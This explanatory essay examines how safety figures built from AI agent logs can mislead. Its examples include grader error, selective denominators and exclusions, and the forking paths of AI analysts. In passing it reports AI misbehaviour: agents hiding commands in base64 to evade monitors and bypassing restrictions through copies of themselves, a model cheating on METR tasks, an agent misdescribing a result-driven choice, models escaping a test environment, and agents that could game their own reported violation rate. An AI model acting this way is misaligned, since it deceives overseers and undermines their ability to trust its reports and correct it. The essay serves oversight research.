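# Misleading averages and pass rates in AI-generated safety reports

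## How agent logs become a headline safety figure

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code, operating websites and sending messages. Each agent leaves a log of its steps, and a large company's agents produce far more logs than people can read. Developers therefore use other AI models, sometimes copies of the same model, to review the logs, count what went wrong and write up the results. The reporter is the system that turns logs into figures, alone or together with the company that built it. The overseer is the person or body that reads the figures and decides whether the agents may continue, may expand or must stop.

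A typical headline figure, the number a report puts first, might be "99.7% of tasks completed without a violation". If that covers 100,000 tasks in a month, 300 tasks involved a violation. The overseer can't tell from this figure whether those were 300 badly named files, or 299 badly named files and a deleted customer database. The figure also leaves out how many of the tasks could have done any harm, who decided what counted as a violation, and what happened to tasks that were never completed.

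Agent logs become a headline safety figure in five steps, each of which loses some information. These steps determine which activity enters the log, how a grader labels each case, which cases stay in and what the rate's denominator is, how the cases combine into one number, and what the overseer sees.

### From log to figure

Safety figures based on agent logs cannot include anything that happened outside the logs. This gap is small but still matters in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which write and run code for its staff. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one run: what the agent saw, its written reasoning, and the commands it issued. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity. None raised an alert of the highest severity, but the significance of that result depends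 on what the monitor would have caught.

The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, which is very good coverage. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. If the same share of trajectories went unmonitored, that would be about 10,000 out of ten million, which could be ten times the number of conversations with a moderate alert. Runs on these setups are also unlikely to be representative of the rest, since an engineer who builds a custom setup usually wants something the standard one does not allow.

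Next, a grader, which can be a model or a rule, labels each logged case as acceptable or a violation and assigns a severity. OpenAI's grader was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, and higher-severity cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It caught agents encoding commands in base64 (a way of rewriting text that hides it from simple filters) to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. A severity label omits most of that detail. Later steps can count only the violations the grader flags, because cases it labels acceptable are not examined again.

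OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with other behaviour they hadn't. This is some evidence that the monitor misses little, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't reveal behaviour that both they and the monitor miss. A model that had started to scheme might also fail to report similar models. A researcher on the project acknowledged this concern and said that several monitors, including older models, review every trajectory.

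The size of the grader's errors matters more than one might expect when violations are rare. The 300 flagged tasks in the earlier example give the overseer a pass rate of 99.7%, but the true number of violations depends on the grader's error rates. If the grader catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags one clean task in a thousand, about 200 of the flags are real, and the true total is about 220. If it never flags a clean task but catches only half of the real violations, the true total is 600.

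Anthropic's research automation index depends even more heavily on its grader. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, set out to show the public how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

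Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted the tasks into 542 nodes at different levels of detail. Anthropic's model Claude then analyzed how staff did each task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude rater assigned the automation levels. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

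In the same data, more than 90% of the work is rated AL3 or above and none is rated AL5, so more than 64% is at AL3, just below the level that counts toward the headline figure. If the rater applied "most of a task" slightly more loosely and moved one tenth of that AL3 work up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32% with no change in the work itself. This does not show that the rater was lenient. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

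Once the labels are in place, the reporter decides which cases to keep and what to use as the denominator, such as tasks, actions, users or hours. In the opening example, "tasks completed" may exclude tasks that stopped partway. If 1,000 further tasks ended early, 400 of them because a monitor stepped in after a violation, then there were 700 violations across all 101,000 tasks. The clean share falls from 99.7% to 99.3%, and the violation rate more than doubles. Counting per action raises the clean share instead. At 40 actions a task, the 100,000 completed tasks contain four million actions, so 300 violations leave more than 99.99% of actions clean, if each violation is a single action.

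Anthropic's oversight figures show how much the unit matters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that an online monitor screened all their actions before execution. The monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. That tiny rate still amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, and an overseer who had to staff a response would want the count.

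A second, offline monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one to two transcripts per 1,000, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. Automated monitoring before execution covers 100% of the agents' actions on that platform, while about one transcript in every one or two million reaches a person. A report could lead with either number and be accurate. Similarly, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety in a sample week of July, or about 12% if one counts only AI-driven research.

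The report then has to reduce the cases to one number or one paragraph. When most cases are mild, an average barely reflects the tail, which is the rare, most severe outcomes. Suppose each of the 300 violations is scored for severity from 1 to 10. If all are trivial, the average is 1.00, and if one of them is the deleted database, scored 10, the average is 1.03. Pooling also hides where the violations occur. If 200 of the 300 occurred among 2,000 tasks with write access to live systems, the violation rate in that stratum (a subgroup that a report shows separately) is 10%, even though the headline pass rate is 99.7%.

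Combining cases can also reveal information, which is why Anthropic built a system to summarise them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company watched for misuse after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a grader that scores one interaction at a time cannot tell which.

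A model first compresses each interaction, which can contain up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and images, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records the user's intent, any real-world outcome and some metadata. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, which a model then uses to write an account, usually for one user at a time, of what that user is doing and what harm might follow. This second summary cites representative interactions so that a human can check it. The prompts also define tiers of harm, and the model's classification determines which accounts people review. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, although its instructions had not explicitly covered them.

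The first stage can reduce detail by a factor of nearly a thousand, so what the summaries keep matters a great deal. Sumers and colleagues had summaries compared with the originals by staff, who judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding about harm. Both figures are themselves pass rates, because a summary passed if a rater answered "Mostly" or better on a four-point scale. If the 98% held across ordinary traffic, a second-stage summary of 300 interactions would draw on about six first-stage summaries that were missing something important.

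The second stage is harder to check, as the researchers acknowledge. Their reviewers read the usage summary first, then read the cited prompts and a random sample of others if they agreed that the summary pointed to a possible violation. This procedure is good at catching false alarms but much weaker at catching summaries that make a harmful account look harmless, because those summaries give reviewers no reason to open the underlying records.

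The last step is display, and an outside evaluation of Anthropic documents it unusually well. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where evidence is missing, which most headline figures do not.

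The information lost at this step can matter to the decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But the evaluators, who had seen a private version of the risk report and much other internal data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An overseer who saw only "risk is low" would have missed the disagreement.

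### Loss, error and selection

The 1,000 tasks that ended early may have been left out of the headline figure for any of three reasons. The logging software may record an outcome only when a task finishes, and nobody thought about the rest. This is honest loss of detail, some of which is unavoidable in any summary, and it doesn't inherently favor higher or lower figures. Or the grader may have seen the early-ended tasks and wrongly labelled them "no outcome". This is grader error, which can bias results in one direction for a long time without anyone intending it. Or the reporter may have computed both versions of the figure, got 99.3% and 99.7%, and printed the higher one. This is selective aggregation, which means choosing what to count, group or average because of how the result will look.

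The overseer sees 99.7% in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. More detail corrects honest loss. Having people relabel a random sample of cases exposes grader error, provided the sample includes cases that the grader passed. Neither does much against selection, since the reporter may have labelled every case correctly and can select any further detail in the same way. A larger log doesn't help either, because it reduces random noise but still lets the reporter choose between two denominators.

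The categories overlap in practice. Sumers and colleagues adjusted their summariser's prompt until its classifications agreed better with human judgement, which is sound engineering. If a developer adjusted the same prompt until the weekly violation rate fell, that would be selection, but anyone who later checked the labels would probably take it for grader error.

### An interest in looking safe

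Selection needs something that favours one result over another, and a company's commercial interests can do that. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that details about AI and its risks have come primarily from the companies themselves, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public as METR published its findings. These interests need not always favour the same result, because a high automation figure might please an investor but alarm a regulator.

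An AI system has an interest in looking safe, in the sense used here, if the process that produces its reports favours safe-looking ones, whether or not the system has motives. Training can create this bias: if a model earned higher scores for reporting clean results, it will tend to report them. Instructions can too, for instance when a prompt asks an agent both to keep its violation rate under 0.5% and to compute that rate. A model without this bias can still serve a developer's objective by running whichever calculation the developer requests. A team can also introduce the bias unintentionally by trying ten versions of a reporting prompt and keeping the one that produces the cleanest-looking dashboard.

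The researcher on OpenAI's monitoring project described the main misbehaviour the monitors find as an obsession with completing the task, or with appearing to complete it. An agent like that, asked to report on its own work, would have an interest in the sense above even if it had no plan to deceive anyone. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether AI systems do select what they report. In principle, one could test for this by keeping the logs the same and changing what the reporter stands to gain or lose. If the reported figures change, the reporter's interest is influencing them.

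An overseer can rarely run that test or rebuild the figures from the logs, but can often specify which rates the report must give, for which groups of cases, with which definitions, and who computes them. Each requirement rules out some of the reporter's choices and leaves others open. Overseers therefore need to know which reporting formats leave the least discretion to a reporter with a stake in the results.

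## The choices a reporter can make without saying anything false

An overseer who asks for "the violation rate" leaves most of the calculation to the reporter, who must decide what counts as a violation, how severe each one was, which tasks to leave out, what to divide by, which days to cover, how to weight the cases, what to compare the result with, and which figure to put first. These decisions are analyst degrees of freedom, which are defensible choices that an analysis leaves open and that can each change the result. The idea comes from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called them "researcher degrees of freedom" and used them to explain how researchers with no wish to deceive could publish so many false findings.

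### An invented week

In another invented example, a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks in a week. In 90,000 of them, the agent can only read files and records. Of these read-only tasks, 90 involve a violation, such as opening a personnel file without permission. In the other 10,000 tasks, the agent has write access to live systems, and 200 of these tasks involve a violation. Three of the 200 violations destroy data. The agent itself undoes another 140, for instance by restoring a setting it should not have changed. Each task has 40 actions, and each task with a violation has exactly one violating action.

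| Possible headline | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 99.71% of tasks had no violation | 290 violations in 100,000 tasks |
| 99.85% of tasks had no violation left standing | 150 violations in 100,000 tasks, after dropping the 140 undone |
| 99.993% of actions were clean | 290 violations in 4,000,000 actions |
| 98.0% of write-access tasks had no violation | 200 violations in 10,000 tasks |
| Agents destroyed data three times | A count |

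Every line in the table is true. The highest violation rate (2%) is about 276 times the lowest (0.00725%), even though the agents behaved identically in both cases.

The 99.85% figure depends on whether a violation still counts after the agent repairs it. There is a fair argument for leaving out the 140 repaired violations, since an agent that repairs its mistakes is better than one that leaves them, and an overseer may care mostly about lasting damage. But the agent still exceeded its authority 140 times, and the next repair might fail.

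A reporter can also choose what the **severity grade** is based on. The week had three critical violations if the grade depends on what the agent did, but none if it depends on what the company finally lost and staff restored all the data from backups. When a language model assigns the grades, the reporter can adjust its instructions and settings. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes this problem in research where a model labels the data. An opportunistic researcher can try several configurations of the model and report only the one that gave the desired result.

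**Exclusions** can be just as easy to justify. Suppose 100 of the 290 violations occurred in 2,000 tasks that ran during a faulty software update. Leaving those tasks out gives 99.81%, and a reporter could truthfully say that they don't reflect normal operation. Experts often have no agreed rule for what to exclude. Simmons and colleagues checked how researchers in about 30 psychology articles discarded reaction times that were "too slow". The cut-offs ranged from one second to five, and there were several rules based on percentages or standard deviations. None was necessarily wrong, so an author could have defended any of them.

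The choice of **denominator** changes the figure most. A rate per action is useful to an overseer who wants to know how often a monitor will have to step in. But it also makes agents that take more actions look safer. An agent that takes 80 actions instead of 40 to do the same work, with the same number of violations, halves its violation rate. As a rate per hour, the three destructive events would be one every 56 hours.

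The **time window** matters most for rare events. If all three destructive events fell on Monday and the following Monday was quiet, a seven-day report that starts on Tuesday contains none. Something similar has happened at Meta, where staff use an AI agent to retrieve and check the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to different users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some staff asked the agent whether their result was statistically significant in any seven-day period. In a number of sessions, the agent itself recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

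**Weighting** is often easy to miss, because a plain average weights every task equally. If the read-only and write-access groups get equal weight instead, the average is 98.95%, the midpoint of 99.9% and 98.0%. The plain average better describes the typical task, while weighting the groups equally gives the riskier work more influence.

The choice of **comparison baseline** can make the same result look like good or bad news. If the violation rate was 0.25% a month ago, 0.40% last week and 0.29% this week, it has fallen by more than a quarter since last week but risen by 16% since last month. A change in the mix of tasks can also mislead, because the pooled rate can fall while the rate in every subgroup rises. A later section works through this reversal.

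Finally, the reporter decides **which figure to show first**. Even a report that includes all five headlines can open with 99.993%, and an overseer with thirty such reports to read may not get to the line about destroyed data.

### Deliberate search and forking paths

Simmons and colleagues showed how far such choices can go by "demonstrating" something impossible. They had students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

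The experiment took place, and every number was correct. The first write-up left out most of the questions the students had answered and a third group of students, who had heard a children's song. It also didn't mention that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without fixing a stopping point in advance. The effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

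The researchers then simulated experiments with no real effect. Being free to choose between two outcome measures and their average raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 9.5%. When experimenters could also choose when to stop collecting data, whether to adjust for gender, and which of three groups to compare, the rate rose to 60.7%. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance. They had considered it a minor offence until they saw the simulations.

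An analyst who is "fishing" tries several calculations and reports the one that worked best. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same problem arises when an analyst runs only one calculation but chooses it in a way that depends on the data. Different data would have led to different choices, each of them reasonable at the time. Gelman and Loken thought this was more common than fishing. They also thought it was harder to recognise, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis tend to conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

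Both can happen in the invented week. A reporter that is fishing computes all the headlines in the table and prints the safest-looking one. A reporter on a forking path reads the logs, notices how many violations the agent undid, decides that an undone violation shouldn't count, and computes 99.85%. If the logs had shown a cluster of violations in a test environment instead, it might have excluded the test environment, also with good reason. If the overseer asks how many versions it calculated, it can honestly say one. But if the reporter always makes whichever exclusion it thinks of after reading the logs, the violation rate it reports will be lower on average than if it applied either rule every week.

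Fishing for a safe figure is a clear case of selective aggregation. A forking path, however, need not involve any preference, and a reporter with no stake in the result might make its figures too harsh about as often as too lenient. A reporter with a stake is more likely to err towards leniency, because reasons to exclude violations come to mind more easily than reasons to include them. Simmons and colleagues point to a large literature showing that people interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour and sincerely believe their justifications.

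Both problems can also arise before the final calculation. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman treats choices in preparing data as equivalent to choices in analysing them. In a safety report, preparation choices include how the grader labels the cases.

### How the choices multiply

Five choices with three options each give 3⁵, or 243, possible reports on the same week, and all eight choices give 6,561. Many would be almost identical and some would make little sense, but a reporter looking for a low violation rate needs only one. The effects of these choices also compound. For example, dropping the undone violations and counting per action gives 99.996%.

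*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines how a researcher's choices affect whether language models appear to show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates toward it. Varying the model, the wording, the treatment of outliers and a few other settings produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, a researcher could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring. A researcher could even pick three models with consistent results from a larger set and report only those, which would make the finding look robust.

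The five headlines differ because they measure different things, not because of random variation. Random variation becomes a problem when the reporter looks for a change, such as an improvement since the last version of the agent. Suppose nothing has changed, and the reporter tests 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level. The probability that none comes out significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one false positive is about 64%. If the tests look for changes in either direction, only half of the false positives will look like improvements on average, and the probability of at least one false improvement is about 40%.

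Real comparisons are rarely independent, because they draw on the same logs, so the false positive rate grows more slowly as comparisons are added. Three independent tests would give a false positive about 14% of the time, while the three overlapping tests that Simmons and colleagues simulated gave one 9.5% of the time. The problem is still serious for rare events. If destructive events happen independently at an average of three a week, about one week in 20 will have none by luck alone, and a reporter that can choose which week to report can choose one of those.

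### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single choice can matter. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

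METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400, because several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate had no data left. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

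An attempt that breaks the rules hasn't solved the task as set, so it is reasonable to count it as a failure. But a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting the attempt as a failure would then underestimate what the model can do. Discarding such attempts avoids that judgement but loses much of the evidence.

METR published all three values and said that none was a robust measurement. Although a time horizon measures a model's capability rather than its behavior, it can mislead in the same way as a violation rate. A shorter time horizon looks safer to an overseer worried about dangerous capabilities, and the standard method gave the shortest of the three. A less open evaluator could have published only that value, 11.3 hours, and truthfully added that it had followed its usual procedure. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term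 trend for its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

### When the analyst is an AI system

Human analysts have always had these choices, but trying them out used to take time. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents each fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and pick one to report. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Daley and colleagues note that people at Meta can request a new metric or time window and get the answer in seconds. Analyst time therefore no longer limits such searches as it once did.

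For a safety report, AI probably saves the most time in grading. Once the logs have labels, a person with a spreadsheet could work through many of the 243 versions in an afternoon. A team of people would need months to relabel 100,000 tasks under a slightly different definition of a violation, while a developer can give an AI grader new instructions and rerun it overnight.

Accurate arithmetic does little to prevent this. Meta's agent chooses which procedures to run, and conventional code calculates every number in its reports, which guards well against invented figures. But the agent still recommended removing the bad days, and the code would have correctly averaged the rest. Meta now audits completed sessions for requests and proposed analyses that search across metrics or time windows for a significant result.

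An audit like that needs a record of the search, and the finished report usually doesn't contain one. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the 160 reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors. The reviewer saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a reader of a published paper would, and most of the chosen analyses were sound when taken one at a time. (AI analysts can disagree widely even when each one's work looks sound, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, and a later section returns to such experiments.)

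Logs make selective reporting easier to detect, but they don't make detection reliable. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect when an automated research system had tried several methods and reported only the best. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, and 70.0% when also given the logs and code.

An agent's account of its choices may also be unreliable. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked an agent to lead with its most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. After its first regression, the agent logged that trying the other outcomes was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then ran the same regression on all six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. The researchers reran the agent on subsets of the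 data, and it picked this analysis at 2.42 times its overall rate when the result looked at least as strong as the original. The log entry may have described the agent's plan accurately without explaining why it chose that outcome.

An overseer can reset an AI analyst and give it slightly different data to see whether its choice changes, which is impossible with a human analyst. Rerunning the AI requires access to the system and its original instructions, which an outside overseer may not have.

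The last difference is that the system writing the report may also have produced the behaviour it is counting. A psychologist who dislikes the results can reanalyse them, but can't make the participants behave differently. An agent that knows during the week how its violation rate will be calculated can change its behaviour to lower the rate. If violations it later reverses don't count, it has a reason to repair its mistakes, which is welcome, but less reason to avoid making them. If the rate is per action, it can lower the rate by splitting its work into smaller steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was broadly similar because it raised the model's score without doing the work the score was meant to measure, but in that case METR did the counting, not the model.

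Training that rewards a low reported rate could favour the same habits even without any plan to deceive. In the invented week, the agents could run an extra 100,000 trivial read-only tasks without a violation. This would halve the overall violation rate to 0.145%, but the three destructive events would still have happened. An auditor who checked the report against the logs would find that every task was real and every violation was counted correctly.

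## The case for reporting average rates on realistic traffic

The writer of a safety report can't lower the violation rate by adding trivial tasks if the tasks are a random sample of what real users asked for. This is a large part of the case for reporting averages over realistic traffic, even though an average can hide a lot. Anyone can also calculate the margin of error of such a rate, compare the rate between two versions of a model, and check after release whether a forecast of it was accurate.

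Suppose a model misbehaves in 35 of every 100,000 responses. A random sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 245 cases, and 95% of such samples would give a rate between about 31 and 39 per 100,000. An overseer could then tell a real doubling of the rate from chance variation. The overseer couldn't do this with twenty alarming transcripts alone, because they might have come from 20,000 conversations or from 20 billion.

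### Why hard test prompts can't give a rate

Before releasing a model, developers often test it on prompts they expect to cause trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in April, reports a test on real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment in 17.8% of them. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated a rate of about 0.056% of responses, more than 300 times lower. The 17.8% figure helps show how the model handles difficult conversations, but OpenAI warns that it does not represent average traffic.

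Tests on hard prompts can also mislead readers about whether failures in real use have become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's hard-prompt tests with what happened in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. On extremism, all four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts, but the rate in real use was 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

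Another problem is that models can often recognise a test. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. A model that can spot a test could behave well only during the test, which would make its results a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. When the researchers replayed real conversations with the model, it classified 5.1% of the transcripts as tests, close to the 5.4% for real use.

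### How deployment simulation works

That replaying is the basis of deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI to estimate real rates before release. It has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next response.
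3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the AI grader's instructions for each kind, and counts. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

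A forecast of how often a problem will occur in real use can be checked against what happens after release. One forecast, of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, turned out to be badly wrong. A pass rate on hard prompts can't be checked this way because it isn't a prediction about real use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the test of GPT-5.4 is more demanding.

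The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The researchers disclose this history and call the final forecasts "outcome-blinded" because they were registered after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post for a wider audience, calls the forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the update.

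### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The best-known result concerns misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported both percentages but not the number of comparisons. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they had produced no failures and so predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven of ten.

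An overseer deciding on a release also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results across all 27 comparisons are more relevant to the decision. The simulation was right in 20 of them (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%), which is a much smaller advantage than in the headline result.

The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of categories and models. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates.

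The researchers had preregistered the claim that their forecasts would beat the assumption that the old rate still held. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real responses, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N, and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value = 0.66), so the result does not support the claim.

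The table shows three categories in which the simulation came closer than the old rate and three in which it did worse. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
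| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best argument for reporting average rates on realistic traffic comes from the results on lying about tools. The rate of such lying more than tripled from the previous model, and an overseer who relied on that model's record would have had no warning of the increase.

The simulation's worst failure was its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a sixfold fall, but the rate more than tripled. Sampling error can't explain a miss that large, so the margin of error in the opening example covers only part of what can go wrong.

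To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations and compared the resulting rates with its real ones. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect a mismatch in the software that generated the responses, and they have since fixed it. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it requires another set of blinded forecasts.

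In the separate test against hard prompts, the simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the April ones. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this turned their method's small average advantage over the old rates into a small disadvantage. They published all these versions, so readers can see how much the result depends on a few inputs.

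OpenAI's post reports a median error of 1.5-fold and worst errors that can be roughly ten times larger. A forecast that is usually within a factor of two is very useful to an overseer, as long as an occasional 20-fold miss would not be a disaster.

### What the rates leave out

The ChatGPT sample excludes temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, and anyone who hasn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models. There may be good privacy or technical reasons for each exclusion, but together they remove much of the work in which an AI system could do serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI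 tools. The public never had access to the versions involved, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, so even a perfect measurement of ChatGPT traffic would not have included them.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. A developer can't let an unreleased model delete real files to measure how often it would. Williams and colleagues therefore replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had a second model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Measuring agents' rates on realistic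 traffic therefore seems feasible, at least for a developer that has all of these records.

Outsiders can run only a less accurate version of this method. When the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They could still identify the better of two models more often than by chance, but only 64% of the time.

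The graders label only the final response in each conversation, so they would miss harm that builds up over several responses, none of which looks bad alone. The earlier turns also come from the old model, so the candidate is never tested on conversations that contain its own earlier mistakes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. This is somewhat reassuring for chat, but less so for agents that work for hours.

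A subtler problem is that using the same AI grader before and after release can hide the grader's errors. If it misses about half of all cases both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are about half the true one. OpenAI tested the monitor it used on GPT-5.5's coding work against 21 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as serious, and the monitor caught 97.6% of them over repeated runs. OpenAI then removed categories from the monitor's instructions to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen. With those categories removed, the monitor would have given fewer than half of the serious cases the severity grade that normally leads to human review.

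A model's flagging rate can fall because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra may well misbehave less, but missed misbehaviour could explain some of the fall.

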